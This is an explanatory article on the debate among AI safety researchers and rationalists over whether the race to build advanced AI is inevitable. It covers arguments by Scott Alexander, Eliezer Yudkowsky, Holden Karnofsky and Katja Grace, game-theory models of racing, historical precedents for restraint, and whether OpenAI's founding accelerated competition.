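# Is the AI race inevitable? The debate among AI safety researchers and rationalists

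## The dispute and the case that the race cannot be stopped

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among the governments behind some of them, to be first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The leading companies, called frontier labs, include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Many people who study this technology think it could cause human extinction. They disagree about whether anyone could have prevented the race and whether anyone can stop it now.

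The debate takes place mostly within two overlapping communities, AI safety and rationalism. The safety community consists of researchers, funders and writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and around the writing of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs at Astral Codex Ten. Many of the safety community's people and much of its funding have come from effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with money and careers. In a passage preserved on the archive page *DeepMind*, Alexander described AI safety as the onetime hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists. By the time he wrote this, in the early 2020s, OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams, so people who feared the technology often worked alongside those building it.

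Both circles wanted to avoid a race before there was one. In the early 2010s, Alexander recalls in the same archive, the plan was to let DeepMind, the first big AI company, go slowly and get everything right. The basic case for going slowly, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* puts it, is that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the systems they build next won't destroy humanity. A lab with a comfortable lead has time for tests, but for a lab that expects to lose, every month of testing makes it more likely that a rival finishes first. Its own care then protects nobody, because the world gets the rival's system. So it cuts back on testing, the rival notices and does the same, and the whole field drifts towards the pace of the least careful lab with a chance of winning. Racing, in this sense, means building AI as fast as possible so as not to lose,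 whether or not that serves the racer. It may well not, since a lab gains nothing by finishing first with a system it cannot control.

### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call the race inevitable tend to conflate three claims: that humanity will eventually build advanced AI, that rivals will race to build it, and, most boldly, that nothing a worried person does will change the speed by much.

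A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Someone might believe that humanity will have superhuman AI by the year 3000 without believing that a handful of companies must race to build it in the 2020s. Rivals might race hard and still slow down when a law or a shortage of chips forces them to. And an engineer's resignation might achieve nothing even if a treaty could halt the industry.

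In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which argues that racing is a choice, Katja Grace (2022) lists a similar mixture of objections she had heard from people around her. One was whether humanity should never build powerful AI and simply die when the sun swallows the Earth. That is an objection to abstaining forever, and it doesn't apply to a fifty-year delay. Another was that slowing AI is futile because you would probably die a few years later anyway, which is a claim about how much time restraint can gain.

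The claim about eventual arrival has a respectable precursor in the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that knowledge accumulates, many people search independently, and a useful capability needs only one successful builder, so over a long enough period someone will fund it.

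The conjecture is conditional, though, and gives no date. Bostrom does not draw the fatalistic conclusion that others often do. In the same book he argues for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every technology is eventually developed, the order still matters a great deal, because a civilisation that learns to control powerful AI before building it is in a far better position than one that learns afterwards. The conclusion that no one can stop the race requires further premises about rivals and about how much influence the people who are worried have.

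### Alexander's catalogue of reasons

Alexander supplied many of those premises in August 2022, in a post titled *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He opened by imagining a "fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmentalists (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). Exxon and Shell would work on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would work on fossil fuel safety, and everyone would go to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI really did work this way. Capabilities work makes AI more powerful and safety work makes it controllable or harmless, yet two of the biggest safety teams were inside the two biggest capabilities companies.

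Alexander allowed that the labs might see nothing odd in this, since the people who build airplanes also try to stop them crashing. But many safety researchers believed that nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligence (make its goals match human ones) and that the best hope was to delay it until somebody did. To them, helping to advance AI looked like the opposite of that plan. So perhaps they should copy the environmentalists, show mild disapproval when a friend takes a job advancing AI capabilities, and push for regulation, even if it is clumsy. He noted that European rules on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had in effect stopped those industries, which counts against the view that technology cannot be held back.

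Why, then, had the safety community not done it? Grace boils the reasons in his post down to three.

The first argument concerns who slows down. Safety advocates have the most influence over American labs, and especially over those whose staff already listen to them. Their pressure therefore slows careful developers without slowing reckless ones. As a result, someone less competent or with worse values would win the race.

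An agreement among all the rivals would solve that problem, but global coordination looks hopeless, particularly with countries that are large, frightening and hard to talk to. In a later review of proposals for a pause, also held in the *DeepMind* archive, Alexander argued that unfriendly countries could carry on. Withholding chips from them would help a little, until their own chips were good enough. After that, a total stop would take either a diplomatic miracle or the kind of coercion Israel has used against Iran's nuclear programme, and great powers that coerce each other this way risk a wider conflict.

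The remaining reason is friendship. Researchers at the labs were friends and allies of the safety community, and their goodwill gave safety concerns a hearing inside the labs. Campaigning against their work would betray them and throw that influence away. This consideration carried weight at the time. In *What just happened?*, a later and regretful history of alignment research, the author describes returning to an old post about OpenAI and discovering that they had strongly downvoted it, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate the company.

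Only the point about coordination bears on whether the race can be stopped. The other two are warnings that the safety community would do harm, or suffer for it, if it tried to stop the race. The worry about slowing the careful labs even contradicts the fatalist claim that nothing worried people do affects the speed of the race, because it assumes they can slow some labs enough to change who wins. If their pressure is as weak as the fatalists think, it can hardly let a rival win.

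In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from late 2025, Alexander judged the effect of safety concerns on that race "too small to matter", so small that he could not be sure of its direction. This greatly weakens the arms-race objection to ordinary safety measures. A full American halt would slow the US far more, and its effect on the race would not necessarily be negligible.

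*America First* responds to the coordination point by raising the possibility that the United States could set the pace of AI progress alone, on the premise that no other country can produce a frontier model. If so, the hard part of the problem, coordination between countries, would be unnecessary. But the argument depends heavily on that premise, and the same essay grants that China has a serious AI sector.

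Readers took *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander's well-known list of reasons against slowing down, as an argument against slowing AI, and some cited him as an authority for that view. In September 2022, when he linked to an interview that presented Grace as his opponent, he said he was not sure she was one, because he had meant the post as "an overview of different opinions". By March 2023 he was asking people to stop citing him against slowing AI. "I'm not against it," he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*. He explained that every few weeks someone had published an essay demanding that AI be slowed, with no specifics, and everyone had agreed but nothing had happened. He had wanted to move the discussion past that stage.

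His comparison also prompted a less flattering explanation of why the two camps were so close. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* argues that both think humanity should aim at a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for reaching it. It likens safety researchers to environmentalists who want cleaner coal and safer pipelines but take for granted that fossil fuels will power the future, which most environmentalists don't assume. The essay calls for an AI counterpart to the advocates of alternative energy, people who want long-term progress and refuse to accept that AGI has to come. If this diagnosis is right, some of the feeling of inevitability comes from what the two camps both hope for, and it tells us less than it seems to about economics or geopolitics. But the diagnosis doesn't show that the rivals would stop.

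### Yudkowsky's time limit

Yudkowsky gave the bleakest version of the case on LessWrong in 2022. He thought people could probably solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, which is how science usually proceeds. But he argued that they would have neither, because time was limited and no lab controlled the deadline.

The steps are these. Powerful computer chips are all over the world, and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. The resources that it takes to build a world-destroying AI therefore fall from year to year. Once the leading actor is able to build one, about five others will be able to within two years. Suppose that the leader sees the danger and holds back, and that the next few do the same. The threshold keeps sinking, and weaker and weaker actors, with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power, come within reach of it.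 Sooner or later one of them goes ahead. Restraint by the strong postpones the deadline and cannot lift it, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the entire Earth. (In 2023 he called for a shutdown of roughly that scope.)

Yudkowsky asserted the two-year figure without deriving it. Recent history gives it some support, because nobody had established a commanding lead. In another passage in the *DeepMind* archive, Alexander observed that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and that small startups matched its image generator about as fast.

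But those followers knew from the leaders' example that the thing could be done and roughly how, and investors could see what it was worth. The speed at which firms copy a leader who is moving fast is a poor guide to how quickly they would advance if the leaders stopped, kept their methods secret and publicly explained why they had stopped. The lag might then be a good deal longer than two years. Others in the rationalist community have raised the opposite concern, that a pause would create an overhang. Computing power and ideas would accumulate unused while careful developers held back, and the next builder could then move faster than anyone could have before.

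The value of a two-year delay depends on what people do with it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the time available matters even when AI systems do most of the alignment research themselves, which suggests that a couple of years late in the race could be more useful than the same amount of time a decade earlier. Yudkowsky's argument shows that voluntary restraint is no permanent solution, but it is much weaker as an argument that restraint wouldn't help.

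### Karnofsky and the players who want to race

Much of the hope for coordination rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory. The police hold two prisoners separately, and each can betray the other or keep silent. Suppose each serves one year if both keep silent and five if both betray. If only one betrays, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner does better by betraying, whatever the other does. He goes free instead of serving one year if the other keeps silent, and serves five years instead of ten if the other betrays. Both reason this way, so both serve five years when they could have served one. Race incentives have the same form, where going slowly corresponds to keeping silent. Each lab does best for itself by going faster, whatever the others do.

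Both players prefer joint restraint to joint betrayal, which makes this a dilemma and not just a fight, and both would gain from a binding agreement. *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing his industry in these terms. He said the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. He compared his decision in 2022 not to release Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to the prisoners' choice, and said he wanted to change the incentives so that the dilemma would disappear.

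Holden Karnofsky, who joined Amodei's company, Anthropic, in 2025, thinks the model is wrong. He previously co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work associated with effective altruism, and sat on OpenAI's board for four years. He set out his view in July 2025 in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He began his case for Anthropic by saying he was not neutral, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, disclosed that Open Philanthropy is the biggest donor to 80,000 Hours.

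Karnofsky accepts the usual moral of the prisoner's dilemma, that you should do the right thing if the world would be better off with everyone who thinks like you doing it. For example, you shouldn't litter. He argues that AI is not such a case, just as a person who fights off tigers in the wilderness has not defected in a prisoner's dilemma. Too many of the players, he says, do not wish they could slow down. Some don't believe in the risks. Others may not care, and would happily take a 10% chance of destroying the world along with a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He expects they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have better odds of winning and an easier time recruiting. In game-theory terms, these players do not prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so they would gain nothing from an agreement to slow down.

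Karnofsky also sees little or no correlation between his own decision to leave the race and anyone else's. He therefore rejects a way out that is popular among rationalists, who sometimes argue that you should choose as though you were choosing for everyone who reasons as you do. That only helps if the others do reason as you do.

He told 80,000 Hours that he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down" if everyone who shares his view that AI is extremely dangerous and ought to go much slower refused to have anything to do with AI companies or capabilities work. He thinks the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent, and progress would slow mainly because the field had lost some able people. He would welcome the slower pace in itself but thinks the exodus would be bad on balance, because he believes some ways of reducing risk are open only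 to a competitive frontier company.

His evidence for this is his own judgement and his position, which he says makes him reasonably well placed to know what the big players tell different people in different settings. Wiblin suggested that the dilemma might have been real around 2019 to 2021, when a few labs led the field and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed that this was roughly right, and that a walkout ten years ago would have slowed AI progress more. He still thought the effect would have been moderate, and the time gained less valuable, because nobody had much use for it then. Wiblin also suggested that today's executives may be more frightened than they let on. Karnofsky replied that he never hides his own alarm and that voicing it seems to change little. He said he would be astonished if secret fear were a fair description of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people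 who build AI in China, and embarrassed if it turned out that everyone had been secretly afraid.

Karnofsky is well informed, and few people have been involved in as many of the relevant discussions, but his estimate is not a measurement. He doesn't say how many capabilities researchers share his fears, or cite a past departure that would show how fast rivals fill a gap. "Slight" is also a little hard to reconcile with his remark in the same conversation that many people think Anthropic has the best models in the world. If worried people built one of the leading labs, their absence might set the field back more than slightly, at least for a while. He also has a personal stake in the estimate, since a large effect would make his own employment much harder to defend. He may still be right, but his argument about what rivals want seems considerably stronger than his argument about how much a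 walkout would achieve.

The argument is also less fatalistic than it may sound. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development until builders could make a very strong case for safety. He sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level without government policy, and says that high assurance would require getting out of the race altogether, with everyone bound by the same rules.

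## Katja Grace's case that racing is a choice

On 22 December 2022, Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI, published a long essay criticizing the habit of dismissing any attempt to slow AI down. She asked whether racing would be good for the rivals, while Karnofsky's argument, made two and a half years later, is about what they want.

Grace has no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI is worth making, but she thinks the first guess should be "probably", and that people should think for a while before they dismiss the whole idea. By slowing down she means cutting the general pace, moving effort from riskier to safer research, or halting some kinds of work until developers have good reason to think them safe. She grants that the safety community already tried not to speed AI up, and that some people were planning to coordinate a slowdown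 later. But hardly anyone in her part of the community was considering active work to slow AI now.

Grace objects most to a double standard. For about fifteen years the community had tried to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, and it met every obstacle with more effort. When that proved hard and outsiders suggested stopping the dangerous machine instead, the community answered that nobody could possibly coordinate so many people. She writes that if Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to alignment in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

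She also suspects that people tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they dismiss a delay because it cannot last forever or a regulation because it would miss one project. Even if Yudkowsky is right that enormous effort would delay AI by only a couple of years, one year is still eight billion person-years, only a small fraction of which has to go to something useful. Geopolitics and public opinion can also shift within a year, as opinion did in February 2020. She doubts his estimate too, because regulation and public distaste often hold a technology back for much longer.

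### Three games

The standard argument for racing treats AI as an arms race. In Grace's version, two players each decide whether to build. Building uses up 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes all 10 of the other's units, for a net gain of 9. If both build, each loses 1. The game is again a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by building whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither built.

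She then changes one rule so that any building at all destroys everything, and calls this version the suicide race. If anyone builds, everyone loses 10, and each builder loses the extra 1. Passing is now always better, because a player whose rival builds will lose 10 either way and would lose 1 more by building too.

Few people are that pessimistic, so in her third game, building AI destroys the world only with some probability, p. If the world survives, the arms-race rules apply.

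| | No risk (arms race) | 50% risk | Certain doom (suicide race) | Risk p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You build, rival passes | 9 | −1 | −11 | 9 − 20p |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 | −1 − 10p |
| You pass, rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 50% risk, each player does best by copying the other. If the rival passes, a player gets 0 by passing too and −1 by building. If the rival builds, the player gets −6 by building too and −10 by passing.

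Grace's payoffs imply the risk levels at which a selfish player would change strategy, though her essay doesn't state them. If the rival passes, building is worthwhile when 9 − 20p is above 0, so the risk p must be below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worthwhile when −1 − 10p is above −10, so the risk must be below 90%. A selfish player therefore always builds when the risk is below 45%, copies the rival when it is between 45% and 90%, and never builds when it is above 90%.

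Game theorists call the middle range a stag hunt, meaning that each player wants to cooperate if the other does. A conditional pause, in which a lab promises to stop if every other major lab does, would be easy to keep in that range because the lab would have no reason to cheat. But the labs would still need to trust each other a lot. At a 50% risk, with the same payoffs, a player should pass only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will pass too. At a 60% risk, being 50% sure is enough.

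Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%, well within the range where everybody builds, which seems to weaken her case. But she warns that she made up the payoffs, and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If extinction instead counts as a loss of 100 for a player, ten times the loss from losing the contest, the lower threshold drops from 45% to about 8%, within the range of the researchers' estimates. The upper threshold stays at 90% because extinction in this game is equally likely whether one player builds or both do, so holding back against a determined builder doesn't reduce the risk.

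That assumption is doubtful, and relaxing it helps her case. In a 2023 article for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, she listed factors that change the game, including how much going slower improves safety and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses her games in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. Rushing makes sense if the competitor will rush, but if the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 points of risk, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning. If a second racer adds some danger, going slowly can even become the only rational choice for both.

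### A racing rival and a 7% risk

Grace also built a fuller model in a spreadsheet, in which two players each divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The more a player puts into capabilities relative to its rival, the more likely it is to build AGI first. Each player's safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's.

She then chose a case that seems to favor racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, which means permanently fixing the values that control it. The rival puts everything into capabilities and is a little less wise than you. Even with aligned AGI, it has a 5% chance of ending up with a mediocre future or worse, and a 5% chance of turning a mediocre lock-in into something terrible. If you put everything into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, and half of your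 safety work carries over to the rival. The best strategy in the model is still to put everything into safety.

A rough calculation, cruder than her spreadsheet, shows why. It scores the best outcome as 100 and everything else as 0. If both players race, nobody does any safety work and the result is worth about 86, whoever wins. If you work only on safety, the rival is certain to win, but with half of full safety, which the calculation treats as an even chance that its AGI is aligned. Aligned AGI in the rival's hands is worth 95 and unaligned AGI 86, so the average is about 90. You lose an even chance of winning an unsafe race, but you make the winner's AGI safer.

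The gain depends mostly on two of her assumptions. It would vanish if the rival ignored your safety research or, on the same rough arithmetic, if the rival would spoil about 14% of good futures instead of 5%. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring permanent dictatorship would put that figure much higher, and should prefer racing to pure safety work in this model. Grace says the model is probably not very good, and that the right speed is sensitive to several numbers within their plausible ranges. This sensitivity undermines the confident claim that a racing rival leaves no choice, though it gives no general reason to go slowly.

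### Precedents for restraint

Grace responds to the idea that technology follows a fixed path by arguing that the world pursues very few of the technologies open to it. Many are worthless, and nobody builds them. She counts an AI that would probably kill the people who switched it on as one of these, and argues that no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it, though people might still do so by mistake.

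She also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided cloning or genetically modifying humans, without any explicit agreement, even though doing so might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a man who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce babies. Economic incentives can also be surprisingly weak even when nobody opposes the technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

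The case she has studied most closely is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering. She described it in 2023 on the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. Researchers were putting cancer-causing genes into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, when someone realized that a strain could spread cancer from person to person and cause a global disaster. Some scientists called for a halt. Many of their colleagues objected, and one said, roughly, that science means going into the jungle even if the tiger eats you, but the moratorium held. The Asilomar Conference of 1975 then sorted experiments into classes, set precautions for each, and banned the most dangerous.

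These cases refute the general claim that people always develop a valuable technology as fast as they can, but it is less clear how far they apply to AI. The Asilomar scientists belonged to a small profession and gave up little money, and Grace told Hear This Idea that she did not know how dangerous their experiments really were. She also guessed that a slowdown is easier before particular people stand to make a lot of money from the technology within the next year. The AI companies passed that point some time ago. Cloning and embryo editing would take a generation to make any country stronger, so a government that abstains risks little in the meantime.

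Nuclear power is an awkward example, because governments restricted the civilian technology while several of them kept building weapons. Non-proliferation has worked well enough that the world has survived a few additional nuclear states, but the same success rate would not be enough if one uncontrolled AI could kill everyone. Biological weapons are closer to what a treaty on AI would have to handle, and the record there is poor. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme despite the convention banning them. None of Grace's examples combines a large, quick commercial reward with a rival who might use the technology to dominate everyone else.

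### Coordination without treaties

Grace thinks coordination takes many forms. People who call it hopeless usually picture one of them, in which every country signs a treaty that each is tempted to break. But the whole world coordinates on not eating sand just because people know it is bad to eat. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, though many people find them handsome, because it would be odd. Norms about acceptable speech can spread even where few people accept the reasons for them, because anyone who fails to enforce them risks a scolding.

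If AI is dangerous enough to be a bad bet for whoever builds it, good information might deter many people from building it, just as people don't eat sand because they know it's bad for them. Failing that, stigma could reduce the number of people working on AI, or many places could adopt similar local rules at once. Scientists could also publish less. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues held back nuclear papers to keep them from helping Germany, and some authors submitted their work to journals to establish priority but asked them to delay publication.

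One weakness of the comparison with sand is that a lab decides only whether to train a model somewhat better than the previous one. That model will very probably be useful and kill nobody, and no one knows at which step this stops being true. Better information about the final danger may not stop anyone from taking the next step, because each step can look beneficial even if the final one is deadly.

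Grace also objects to the "we" in "if we slow down, China will win". She argues that if the United States would gladly restrain AI if it didn't fear China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, and somebody could point this out to people there. On Hear This Idea, she floated what she called a wild proposal, that America slow down a lot on its own. Negotiating a promise not to rush ahead suggests that rushing ahead would be an advantage. Stopping without a deal would be a sacrifice, and so would be good evidence that Americans believed in the danger. But if the Chinese government thought the danger was small, it might just take the lead.

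### Friends at the labs

Alexander's list of reasons against slowing down included the worry that pressing for it would betray friends who build AI. Grace quotes a similar fear from the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as enemies and Luddites.

She answers that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world and many think AI might, so pushing for caution is cooperating with them. She adds that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else, so a call for caution doesn't violate their rights. She thinks people who say "we shouldn't defect" often mean "we might get punished", which may be a good reason to keep quiet but reflects a power imbalance rather than a duty of loyalty. Talk of betrayal also makes matters worse, just as a man who called every evening with friends "cheating on my partner"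 would give his partner reason to feel hurt. And even if it would be a betrayal for the safety community to push for caution, billions of people outside it owe the labs nothing and have just as much at stake.

This answers the moral charge better than the practical one. Researchers who feel attacked may stop listening even if the feeling is unjustified, and Grace concedes that people in charge of AI development could respond badly.

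### Would a pause store up trouble?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on a draft of Grace's essay, was sceptical of actively slowing AI down, even if it were feasible. Besides the familiar worry about penalising careful labs, he feared that an overhang of unused computing power and better algorithms would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* reframes this fear as an answerable question about whether progress after a pause resumes at its old rate or catches up to where it would have been.

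AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for historical cases of catching up after a pause. It found only one case in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed, the land speed record. The record stalled in 1939 because of the war and climbed steeply from 1963, when cars began to use the jet engines that aircraft makers had developed in the meantime. Even then, it did not quite return to its old trend.

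The same post suggests why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the rules on recombinant DNA are still stricter than they were before the moratorium. Investors and talented people move elsewhere and may not all come back. And if AI companies bought fewer chips, chipmakers would have less reason to improve them. These are reasonable explanations, though AI Impacts is Grace's own project, and a lack of precedents is weak evidence if AI is unusual. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog argues that it is, because most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

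Carlsmith also cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up a little over two years after the leader stopped. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this link by assuming that slower growth in spending on computing power also slows algorithmic progress. Their model also assumes that there is no runaway in which AI improves its own software without more chips, which is the case that worries many people most.

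The size of the overhang depends heavily on what the pause covers. A short ban on the largest training runs, with data centre construction and research continuing, would create the largest overhang. A longer pause that also limited chips would create a smaller one. Shah's objection is a better argument for designing a pause carefully than for not having one. Grace had acknowledged in the essay that fast progress now might be smoother and therefore safer, and said she knew of no decisive analysis either way.

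### Players act on the risk they believe in

A harder problem for Grace is that players in her third game act on their own estimates of p. If the true risk is 95% but a chief executive believes it is 2%, he builds, and given his estimate, that is the right choice. Carlsmith accepts Karnofsky's point that such a player would not even want a deal. One such player can be enough to prevent cooperation in a stag hunt, because if he is certain to build, the others must again choose between −6 and −10.

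The stakes can also differ from person to person. Grace wrote in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters a great deal to investors and researchers chasing fame and fortune. Their private incentives may put them in an arms race even when society is in something closer to a suicide race.

Grace answers that beliefs can change, and more easily than safety researchers suppose. She describes explaining AI risk to drivers, to her therapist and to a make-up artist at Sephora, who gave her an extended rant about its dangers. She guesses that the stubborn sceptics are concentrated in intellectual circles close to the safety community. She also guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, but admits that she has little evidence for this. Her conversations with strangers are thin evidence too, and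 members of the public don't decide how fast frontier labs move. But voters can influence the labs through governments, and a law binds executives whether they think the risk is 2% or 50%.

### The Trojan horse race

More than three years later, the companies were going as fast as they could. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China.

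In April 2026, Grace argued that none of this refuted her. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes racing from having an incentive to race, since companies can build AI very fast even if going fast is not their best selfish move. Champions playing chess in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers are still playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament, and any of them who want a prize have a bad strategy.

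The distinction matters because people use "it's a race" to justify imposing great risks on everyone else, and to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, on the assumption that rivals with so much to gain can't be persuaded. Both justifications require that the incentives really are those of a race, and the fact that everyone is racing doesn't establish that. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, also argues that racing is not in the major players' interest, because the case for it underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives.

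Grace uses an analogy to distinguish behaviour from incentives. Several cities are each trying to drag a huge wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Grace asks whether other cities pulling in horses is a good enough reason to want the biggest one in your own town square.

LessWrong commenters on *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that the story gives each city its own walls. They argued that a misaligned AI would not destroy only its maker, so the competitors are more like people in one city pulling horses into different districts. One commenter concluded that a rational player must either play as hard as possible or find a way to stop the game.

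The objection identifies a real gap in the image. It also matches the upper threshold in Grace's third game, where a player facing a determined builder should build too unless doom is nearly certain. But it depends on a second horse adding little to the danger, and it doesn't support the second excuse. A player who believes that any horse in the city may kill him has good reason to try to talk the others out of pulling one in.

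## Whether the safety community sped up the race

Some of the people who feared AI most responded by starting AI companies. Elon Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind in 2013 (Greenspun, 2023, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*). A year later, he told a symposium at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, warned him that people wouldn't be safe even in a colony on Mars, because a superintelligent AI would follow them there. Google bought DeepMind, and in December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit counterweight.

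People who distrusted the existing AI labs repeatedly added new competitors. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told Yascha Mounk in an interview that the early talks between Musk and Altman were all about being safer than DeepMind. DeepMind's own scientific founders, Hassabis and Shane Legg, had met at a lecture on safety. In 2021 a group left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough, and founded Anthropic. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023 after years of warning about AI, as Pastis (2023) noted in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*

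In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation" and humanity's chances of survival, and that nothing else its founders had done with their lives mattered much by comparison. He repeated the accusation to the journalist Ezra Klein in October 2025. Big Think quotes him as saying that he realized on the day of the launch that humanity probably wouldn't survive.

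There is little evidence for the spirit of cooperation. When LessWrong discussed the tweet, one reader asked what cooperation OpenAI had destroyed, and another doubted that the labs would have cooperated over the following six years even if OpenAI had not existed. Alexander remembers a plan to let DeepMind go slowly, but this was a hope among people around the lab, and Google already owned DeepMind when OpenAI appeared. Yudkowsky also played a part by introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who made the first major investment in the company.

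### How another lab adds speed

Critics have a better argument when they explain how a new lab could speed up the others. Ben Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, pointed out that OpenAI had ended DeepMind's comfortable lead, which had allowed time to check dangerous work. He added that each team trusts itself more than its rival, so a team that sees its rival hurrying may release a system it thinks is probably safe before the rival releases one it thinks is probably unsafe. OpenAI also planned to publish its research, which would help competitors who might care less about safety than either lab.

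Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI would do harm by drawing money, attention and talent away from people working directly on alignment. The labs' research seems to have been relevant after all, so his warning about an arms race matters more than he expected.

A LessWrong commenter updated the list in 2021. By then OpenAI had published its scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, more computing power and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). It had also built GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. Investors and rivals could now estimate roughly what their money would buy. The commenter granted that other labs would probably have appeared before the most dangerous period anyway, and that someone would presumably have made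 the discoveries eventually, but argued that OpenAI had made them happen sooner.

Another participant defended openness, arguing that a lab has less reason to rush if it knows where its rivals are and that it could catch up within weeks by reading their papers. Arms-control treaties rely on inspection for the same reason. But the leading labs could share information with each other without publishing it, and publishing creates more rivals to keep track of.

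Historical evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's work attracted competitors. The journalist Karen Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into large language models after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Researchers at Google and Meta pressed their companies to do the same, but executives weren't interested, and the big Chinese companies treated such models as one line of research among many. This changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Google declared a "code red" and merged its AI efforts, Meta put its resources into catching up, and Chinese investors began to fund enormous models.

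### Would someone else have done it?

The people building GPT-3 expected another company to do the same thing soon if they held back. Hao's reporting suggests it would have taken longer. She concludes that even Silicon Valley's other companies and investors didn't put vast sums into scaling until ChatGPT showed that it paid. A Chinese researcher told her that nobody in China could have raised a billion dollars for a technology whose use was still so unclear.

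But this covers only the few years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and some of its own researchers were asking for the computing power to build bigger ones. Google's executives might have given in one year later or five years later. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic who has worked with research teams at the AI Safety Camp, guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. A more sympathetic participant on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that people with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The two guesses are about different things, and neither is based on a model that anyone could check.

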